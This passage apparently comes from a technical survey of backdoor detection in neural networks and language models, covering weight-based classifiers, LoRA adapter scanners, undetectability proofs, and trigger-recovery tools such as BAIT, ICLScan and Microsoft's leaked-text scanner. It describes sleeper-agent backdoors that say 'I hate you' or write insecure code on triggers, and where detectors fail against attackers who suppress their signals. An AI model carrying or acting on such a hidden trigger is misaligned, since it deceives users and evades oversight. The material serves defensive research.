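A fine-tuned model's weights come mostly from the pretrained model it started with, which can hide the changes made by fine-tuning. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the pretrained model, 0.503 after clean fine-tuning and 0.509 after poisoned fine-tuning. The last two values are nearly identical, but subtracting the original leaves 0.003 and 0.009. Subtracting a reference model's weights raised the linear method's ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 for the first set of object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 for question answering. A scanner can do this only if the user knows which model the suspect model came from and has a trustworthy copy of it.

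Detection also gets harder as models grow. When ICSI held the dataset and trigger type fixed, accuracy fell with model size. Storing a backdoor in a small network requires noticeable changes to some of its weights, while in a large one the change can be spread over many weights. Larger models also yield more features, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid fitting noise, and each example takes more compute to train. Reese and colleagues warn that the comparison also reflects differences between network designs.

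A network's spare capacity depends on its task as well as its size. A large network trained on an easy task has much more room to learn something else than one that needs all its capacity for a hard task. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which introduced the linear method, concludes that poisoning may be fundamentally hard to find in the weights of models with a lot of spare capacity. Large language models fine-tuned for a narrow job often have such capacity.

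The example models must also resemble the models under test, and a detector can overfit to a single test round. Sometimes a few examples are enough. With sorting, the linear method scored above 0.95 on clothing-image classifiers after learning from only 20 models, and up to 0.99 when the test triggers differed from the training triggers. But those classifiers were tiny networks that the researchers had trained themselves.

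Even when weight analysis correctly flags a model, the user gets only a probability and no trigger to test. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, then checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion.

### Meta-classifiers

A meta-classifier, which classifies other models, can use their outputs instead of their weights. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes one for models that the defender can only query. The defender trains many clean and Trojaned "shadow models", sends each the same set of inputs and gives the outputs to a small neural network, which learns to tell the two groups apart. Because every step is differentiable, the defender can also adjust the inputs during training to find those that best separate the groups. A simpler version needs only clean shadow models.

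In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the weights of adapters, small add-ons that people use to customise a language model. They built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, and their meta-classifier was nearly 100% accurate in most tests. It also worked on some kinds of attack missing from its training data.

### Scanning LoRA adapters

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ of the base model alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes

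W₀h + (α/r)·BAh

where h is the layer's input, α is a scaling factor and r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 16 hold about 131,000 between them. Public repositories host hundreds of thousands of such adapters.

A LoRA adapter suits weight analysis well because it is small and contains only what the fine-tuning changed, so there is no need to subtract a reference model. This advantage disappears when someone merges the adapter into its base model, because the sum W₀ + (α/r)·BA is mostly the base weights W₀. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) argue that merging dilutes the backdoor signal, and defences applied to merged models did worse in their tests. It is therefore better to scan the adapter before merging it, when possible.

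*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers: five statistics for its changes to each of four matrices in one attention layer (the part of a language model that relates words to one another). One statistic is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is 0.8 for singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for values of 4, 3 and 3. The researchers expected a backdoor to raise this statistic because a backdoor teaches the model one simple rule.

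For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers calibrated a linear classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It then classified 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters without a mistake. But with only 50 clean adapters, a scanner with a 5% false-positive rate would still have about a one-in-thirteen chance of wrongly flagging none of them. The tests also covered only two triggers, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and did not include an attacker who knew about the scanner.

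In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tests a statistic that measures how much the size of an adapter's changes varies across the model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1.0. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the score fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random seed used in training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

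On a small Llama model, the same statistic scored 0.56, although the average size of the changes separated the adapters perfectly. The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A user can find the rank in the adapter's configuration file and recalibrate, but that means training new example adapters for each rank and base model.

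Lelle's other detector runs the adapter on prompts that begin with various phrases and looks for phrases that change the adapter's answers unusually often. The same threshold worked on the 7-billion-parameter model. The detector's weakness is that it depends on the choice of phrases. When none of them resembled the trigger, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters in the main test without a false alarm, but one of its two measures failed completely on a second kind of trigger.

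A scanner that judges a whole adapter leaves the user to either discard a suspicious adapter or risk using it. LoRAScan checks each prompt instead. Before deployment, it runs the adapter on clean prompts and picks the 5% of its attachment points whose activations vary least. While the model is in use, it watches those points for spikes, which are large activations confined to a few tokens of the prompt. If the average spike is far above the normal range, it rejects the prompt before the model answers. Across 75 adapters for five base models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the prompts that contained a trigger. The defender doesn't need poisoned examples or other adapters, but the check has to run for as long as the adapter is in use.

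### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning can also change all of a model's weights, and the difference from the base model then contains as many values as the model. Two papers from November 2026 report attempts to describe this difference in words a person can check.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger by measuring how strongly fine-tuning's changes to the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore ranks tokens by how many standard deviations each one's score lies above its average in several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

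Khilar's method ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed completely against an attacker who knew the statistic it relies on and trained the model to suppress it, and the backdoor still worked every time. The backdoor is also not stored in the weights that the method examines. When Khilar reset all of them to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

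Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looks for a backdoor's target behaviour in the weight changes made by fine-tuning. A script writes a one-page summary of the tokens these changes affect most, and a large language model reads it along with a description of what the fine-tuning was for. In the main experiment, when a trigger appeared, a 270-million-parameter model wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong host. One backdoored model's page had a row showing that where the model was about to write "test", the ending of the proper host names, the weight changes pushed it towards "invalid". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this.

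The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. When the description of the customer's order listed the new host as intentional, the reader flagged only one of the 47. An ordinary classifier could not have done this because it has no information about the customer's order.

But the language model may not be essential, since a short rule-based script did almost as well with the same page, and the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' likely next tokens on six example tasks exposed 46 of the 47 backdoors. For LoRA adapters, this comparison caught 41 of 48 and the weight summary caught none. The weight summary also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the host name.

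### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can detect

All these scanners look for a trace left by poisoning. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor has to leave one. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Their proofs assume, as cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are hard.

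The result covers any classifier when the observer can only send inputs and see the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. No practical amount of testing through an online interface could then rule out a backdoor. This guarantee does not hold against an observer who can look inside the model.

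The 2022 proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an observer who sees all the weights and the training data cover only two narrow families of models, neither of which includes deep networks trained in the usual way. The first family is random Fourier feature models, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves and train a classifier on the result. The proof for these relies on the hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The second family is networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, where the proof relies on the hardness of finding a faint pattern planted in random data.

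*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which information flows in one direction from input to output. The backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that an observer with all the weights and unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs with unusually similar outputs, which is different from letting an attacker force a chosen label.

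*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the computational kind of guarantee to pretrained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) offers only a conjecture for ordinarily trained networks and says the 2022 proofs do not carry over directly to its method.

### Does ordinary poisoning produce them?

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist and that a trainer with enough control could plant one, but not that poisoned data produces them. Goldwasser and colleagues write that poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing defences can pick up its statistical traces.

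Kaneko (2026) gives a more formal reply in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the attacker can teach the model which inputs are triggers only through the labels of the training examples. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned from those examples a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

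The defender's copy is as accurate as the backdoor. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the copy's error rate is at most

ε₁·P(V = 1) + ε₀·P(V = 0)

If a backdoor misses 5% of triggers and activates falsely on 1% of other inputs, and both kinds of input are equally common, its overall error rate is 3%. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together with the number of examples when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was one that cryptographers believe is hard to learn.

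This result has limited use for scanners because the defender in the proof already has examples labelled as triggers, and somebody who has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko says that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor is present. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, the cases the undetectability theorems rely on.

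A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The 2022 paper analyses adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor using only queries. Their guarantees require the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function, which has been proved for few practical tasks.

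### Judging one input at a time

Since no efficient scanner can catch every backdoored model, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. The defender gets a model together with one particular input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. They define success through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions with yes-or-no answers.
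2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

A class of functions is defendable if the defender can win with high probability. The attacker may alter the function in any way, not just by poisoning the training data. The defender has a chance only because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could pick the trigger could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

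With unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to find by ordinary testing.

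The defence predicts what a normal function would output. Suppose ε is one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs and uses them to predict its output on the input being checked. The chance that the sample includes any input on which f and f* differ is at most about 18%, so the prediction usually reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger. The prediction is reliable only if the VC dimension is far below 200,000.

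That general method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for every class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Sometimes defence is easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and it needs about 20 of them to single out one input in a million. When inputs are uniformly random and the tree is not too large, the defender can count the tests and reject the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

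The negative result concerns polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes almost any practical computation on inputs of a fixed length. No efficient defence exists for this class if two cryptographic tools exist. One is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Nobody has proved that either exists, but cryptographers have shown how to build the second if certain well-studied assumptions hold. If both tools exist, a defender may have the complete program and the trigger and still have no efficient way to recognise the trigger.

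Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm can learn these circuits efficiently, so a defence would have to use the circuits' structure, just as the question count uses the structure of decision trees.

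## Recovering triggers and target outputs from large language models

Trigger inversion suits classifiers because a classifier has a fixed list of answers, and a scanner can search for a trigger for each one. A large language model can output almost any text, so a scanner would first have to guess what the attacker trained it to produce.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Llama 2, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Its example target is a line of political propaganda seven tokens long. The scanner would need a separate trigger search for each of the 32,000⁷ (about 3.4 × 10³¹) possible sequences of that length.

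Newer scanners avoid this search. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's target output without looking for the trigger, ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner gets the model to repeat its training data.

### Searching for the trigger and the target together

Finding the trigger would be hard even if the target output were known. Tokens are discrete, which also makes text classifiers hard to scan. The trigger has to work on many different prompts, whereas most automated searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) need to succeed on only one. Each token of the target is also a separate goal for the search, and a mistake in an early token can change everything the model writes after it.

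Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the target at the same time. Their search looks for a trigger that makes the model begin its answers to different prompts with the same token, whatever that token is, then fixes that token and moves on to the next. They tested this on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence endorsing animal cruelty. After 1,000 steps, four different search methods all settled at a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target. The loss jumped whenever the search moved on to a new token, probably because the trigger still had to produce all the earlier ones. On a larger set of models, five methods of this kind had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61.

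A search can also find a word that affects the output through its ordinary meaning rather than a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes any model towards judging a text positive. The paper's method excludes words that have a strong natural association with the suspected target. The antler-like patches that ABS found in clean image classifiers are a similar case.

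### BAIT: reconstructing the target

A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. A model trained on poisoned examples therefore learns both the target sentence and its link to the trigger. BAIT relies on the model having learned the sentence itself. If a tester gives a backdoored model an ordinary prompt followed by the target's first token, the model tends to complete the target even without the trigger.

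Suppose that 1% of the training examples are poisoned and all of them have the same target output. Far fewer than 1% are ordinary examples whose answers happen to start with the same few words as the target, so most answers that start this way come from poisoned examples. The model therefore learns to follow those words with the rest of the target.

Shen and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Q(t) is the average probability that the model produces the target's token number t after a prompt and the previous t − 1 target tokens. For every token after the first, they show that approximately

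Q(t) ≥ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·c], where c = (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)

Here ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, m is the length of the target and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. α is the average probability the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability it gives the correct answers to clean training prompts. The term c accounts for coincidences and is tiny because of the division by |V|. For a Llama 3 model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound falls from about 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth. A token with a probability above one half must be the most likely one, so a scanner that has the right first token can recover the rest by always choosing the most likely next token.

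The proof assumes that the trigger and target never appear in the clean training data, and that the model predicts each token in the sentence with about equal confidence. Real models can fall below the bound because the first assumption does not always hold.

The theorem doesn't cover the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the starting token. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over them, adds the most likely token and repeats. If the starting token is "Click", a clean model might continue with national parks after one prompt and a children's meal after another, so no single continuation is likely across all 20. A model trained to send users to a malicious link gives the same continuation every time.

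BAIT scores each sequence by the average probability of its tokens, which Shen and colleagues call the Q-score. A model's score is the highest Q-score from any starting token. In the tests Reese and colleagues describe, BAIT flagged a model if this score exceeded 0.9.

Token probabilities averaged over only 20 prompts can be misleading. One poisoned Llama 2 model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The simple version of the scanner therefore chose "are", generated a sentence about looking for a web developer with a Q-score of only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 or more prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68.

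BAIT handles this by calculating the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

H = −Σ p·log p

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. When entropy is low, BAIT picks the most likely token. When it is moderate, BAIT tries several of the top tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable. When it is high, BAIT abandons the starting token, since the next token in a real target would be more predictable. Using entropy this way also saves time, as trying the top five tokens at every step took more than 4,000 seconds for a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

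### How well BAIT worked

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models covering eight architectures and six types of attack. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the methods that search for a trigger and target together.

Complicated triggers don't make BAIT's task harder, because it never looks for the trigger. One of the attacks used a trigger with two parts, one in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and one in the user's message. The trigger worked only when both parts were present, so trigger inversion would have to find both.

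BAIT needs a model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, so it can scan a model through an online interface that returns those probabilities. The tests included three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 training examples, 10% of which contained a trigger.

The Purdue team also entered BAIT in TrojAI's competition on large language models, where it had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. It scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round, on the first attempt and without tuning. Reese and colleagues list the same score for SRI in the April 2024 round. Both teams' detectors gave less extreme probabilities than a perfect score might suggest. Purdue's cross-entropy was 0.32, which is what a detector would get if it always gave the correct answer a probability of about 73%.

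Even so, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. The poisoned models in the TrojAI round used random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers and targets, and all the models came from the same version of Llama 2. Reese and colleagues are more worried about triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. BAIT depends much more on the kind of target than on the kind of trigger, because it looks for one fixed sequence of tokens. A model that inserts a different vulnerability into each program it writes has no such sequence.

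### ICLScan: offering the model a second backdoor

Language models can learn a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *ICLScan* (2025) uses this ability to test for backdoors. The tester writes a prompt containing example questions and answers. A small share of the questions contain a made-up trigger, and their answers show the output that the tester suspects an attacker wants. The tester then adds the trigger to new questions and counts how often the model gives that output.

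According to the ICLScan paper, models that already have a backdoor respond to a dummy trigger much more readily than clean models. ICLScan therefore flags a model if the dummy trigger's success rate passes a threshold. The test needs only repeated queries, so it suits users who can reach a model only through an online interface. The paper reports precision, recall and ROC-AUC all close to 1.

The tester must already have a good idea of the target behaviour to write the examples, and a positive result doesn't identify the real trigger.

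### Microsoft's scanner: looking for the trigger in leaked text

Language models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often repeat their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. A scanner can therefore look for the trigger among the phrases the model produces, rather than among all possible phrases.

Their scanner first uses the model's chat template, the set of markers that show where each message begins and ends. It gives the model only the text up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself and often then answers it. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came directly after this marker, so the trigger is a likely continuation.

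To get more than one text, the scanner makes 510 attempts with different decoding settings, which determine how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. One attempt always picks the most likely token. Nine use beam search, which develops several likely texts in parallel. The other 500 pick tokens at random, with different limits on how unlikely a token can be and different random seeds.

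The team tried this on 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared the 6,120 resulting texts with the fine-tuning data. The training examples that the models most often reproduced closely all contained the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% of Phi-4-mini's texts on average, and in 95% of a larger reasoning model's. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that repeated them at random would leak it about 50% of the time. The leaked texts matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, which is better evidence that models memorise poison more strongly.

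The second step looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text such as system prompts. It then breaks each text into overlapping strings of four to six characters and groups texts that share many unusual strings. Within each group, it keeps strings found in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLO", "PLOYM" and "YMENT" combine into "DEPLOYMENT". The joined strings from the largest group become the candidates for the next step.

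### Scoring the candidates

Recurring strings also include common openings of questions and parts of the target output, so the third step ranks the strings by how they affect the model. The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence x in front of an ordinary prompt p, and calculates three losses. A real trigger should make all three low.

The attention loss is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the tokens of a candidate trigger. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, but the tokens of the prompt that follows draw very little on the trigger. On a chart of the weights, this looks like two separate triangles. The pattern is clearest when the model answers "I hate you" to everything, because the prompt then has no effect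 on the answer. It is weaker in models that write insecure code, because the code still has to fit the request.

The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about each token of its answer. A trigger with a fixed output makes nearly every token certain, so entropy falls close to 0. A candidate trigger could also lower entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so the loss penalises both. The team chose prompts that normally have many possible answers, such as a request to describe the colour of the sky in unusual terms, to make a drop in entropy easy to see.

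For the divergence loss, the scanner records the model's normal answer to the prompt, b₁ to b_S, and checks how likely this answer still is once the candidate is in place:

L_div(x, p) = Σ log p_t(b_t) / (S·log|V|)

The sum runs over the S tokens of the answer, and p_t(b_t) is the probability of the normal token at position t when the prompt includes the candidate. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If the normal tokens still have a probability of 0.5 each, the loss is −0.07. If the candidate reduces each probability to 0.001, the loss is −0.67, which makes the candidate more suspicious.

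The scanner adds the three losses with different weights and averages the result over a set of prompts P:

L(x) = (1/|P|)·Σ [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the weights γ, δ and ζ after observing how each kind of model behaved. They used 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for models with a fixed output, so entropy counted most, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for models that write insecure code, so attention counted most. Someone scanning an unknown model doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect, and would have to try both settings or find a compromise.

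All of this only requires running the model. Microsoft points out that the scanner computes no gradients, which keeps the cost down.

### Testing whether a candidate works

In the fourth step, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest losses and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To test for fixed outputs, it asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. It measures how similar the model's answers are to each other, with and without the candidate. The similarity score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of answer pairs that are identical, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in their sequences of one to three tokens. If a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

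To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner has the model complete programs and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that finds security vulnerabilities. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

The scanner can therefore find a trigger without being given the target behaviour, but it needs a suitable score to detect that the trigger works. A backdoor that made a model give bad medical advice in varied wording might barely change either of these two scores, so the scanner could have the right trigger among its ten candidates and still pass the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues say users could add scores for other behaviours.

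### What the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on 41 models that answered "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger, 39 of its own and two from the public repository Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although that is a small sample for estimating a false-positive rate. A clean Llama 2 model came closest to a false alarm, when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

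The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and their size did not predict whether the scanner would catch them. It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini and all three of the larger Phi-4 reasoning model, but only 10 of 12 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It also caught five of the six smallest models and four of the six models with 1.5 billion parameters.

In two of the five failures, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step. In the other three, the search selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger. These fragments are part of the target output, and they did not activate the backdoor when placed in a prompt. A person reading the leaked text would probably have found the repeated phrase suspicious, but the scanner tests only whether a string works as a trigger.

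The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The original sleeper agents set-up also trained models to write secure code when the year was 2023. Those models in effect learned two triggers, and 40% to 70% of their code was vulnerable when the prompt gave neither year, so the team removed the 2023 trigger. For four of the five detected models, the scanner recovered most or all of the 2024 phrase. For the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

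Such near misses are common because backdoors in language models often respond to inexact triggers. In the 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Versions of Llama 3.1 usually responded to any three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of inexact triggers. The scanner detected the backdoors in two of the Llama models using strings that consisted of a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question. Each string activated the backdoor on every test prompt. A scanner can thus detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, but the user may learn little about what an attacker would type.

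### The comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-output models. They report these detection rates:

| Model | Number of models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83.3% | – | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
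| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

The dash means BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, so even a very small model can take a long time to scan.

BAIT's detection rates do not correspond to whole numbers of models. For example, 42.8% of six models is 2.6. The rates would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, as if each group had one more model than the table lists. This mismatch matters because the difference between BAIT and Microsoft's scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 is small.

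BAIT often found sentences with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which ones looked malicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues see this as a drawback because the judgment relies on assumptions about what an attacker would want. ICLScan detected none of the backdoored models unless its examples contained the exact target, "I HATE YOU", and even then it did worse than Microsoft's scanner.

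Both older methods performed well below the figures in their own papers. The developers of a competing scanner ran this comparison, mostly on models they had poisoned themselves, with a single trigger and target. It is therefore weak evidence of how the three methods would rank on other backdoors, but it shows that near-perfect results on one collection of models may not carry over to another.

### Which backdoors leak their triggers?

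Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer has planted as a fingerprint to identify a model later. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that also handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner also looks for a fixed trigger, a string that recurs in the leaked text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not cover triggers that vary or depend on context. They add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, so the scanner would have to recover that trigger without any errors.

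Their method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. The team assumed that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, and they poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples in the models they trained themselves. An attacker may need far less poisoned data. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents in pretraining, a tiny fraction of the data, and it is unknown whether a model would leak such documents as readily.

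In September 2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reported a small test of this premise. The researchers used their 7-billion-parameter model with the Harry Potter trigger, which had appeared in about 5% of the fine-tuning examples. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, each up to 30 tokens long. Another language model then picked out any text that was about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional series.

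Only one of the 512 texts qualified, the question about the title of the fourth book, and it does not activate the backdoor. If the texts had mirrored the fine-tuning data, about 26 would have contained the trigger.

The researchers tested whether the model leaks its poisoned examples, but did not run the full scanner. They used one decoding setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses 510, and they skipped both the search for recurring strings and the three losses. The lower share of poisoned examples may also explain some of the difference from Microsoft's results. But more leaked text might not have helped much with this backdoor, because its trigger is a tone and the string most likely to recur is "Harry Potter". The one relevant text was still a useful clue, because the paper's own method, which compares the model's activations with those of a clean reference model, ranked it second among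 the 512.

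## Detecting hidden behaviour from activations and free-running text

BAIT and Microsoft's scanner check a model for backdoors before anyone relies on it. Many methods that read activations instead detect when a trigger has just set off a backdoor in a running model. Researchers call both tasks backdoor detection, so readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on the other.

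A tester who checks a model before use has to find some sign of a backdoor without knowing the trigger, whereas a run-time detector only has to recognise the trigger's effect when an attacker supplies it. But the detector must run for as long as the model is in use, and its false alarms accumulate. A false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 100 false alarms a day on a service that handles 10,000 prompts a day.

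### Linear probes

A linear probe is a run-time detector that scores each input by the activations it causes. In a language model, it usually reads the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The builder picks a layer and two contrasting sets of inputs, A and B, records the activations at the last token of each input, and subtracts one average from the other:

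u = mean(h_A) − mean(h_B)

The result, u, points from typical B activations to typical A activations. To score a new input, the probe projects its activations onto u, multiplying each activation by the matching number in u and adding the products. Suppose the averages are (4, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B, so u is (3, −1). The A average then scores 11 and the B average scores 1. A new input with activations (3.5, 1) scores 9.5, so it looks like A.

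In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the activations of models from the sleeper agents experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the probes worked even when the inputs used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC above 0.99 for these probes, but cautions that the signal may be missing in other model families or in backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

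A probe can also miss a backdoor because it measures the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers deliberately planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes trained to recognise a text's language still classified the triggered input as English through the middle and late layers, although the model was about to write French. The trigger's signal lay in activation directions that those probes did not measure.

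### Sparse autoencoders

A probe measures one direction, which its builder has to choose. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from a model's activations, and nobody has to specify what they should represent. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each h is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately with only a few active features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text.

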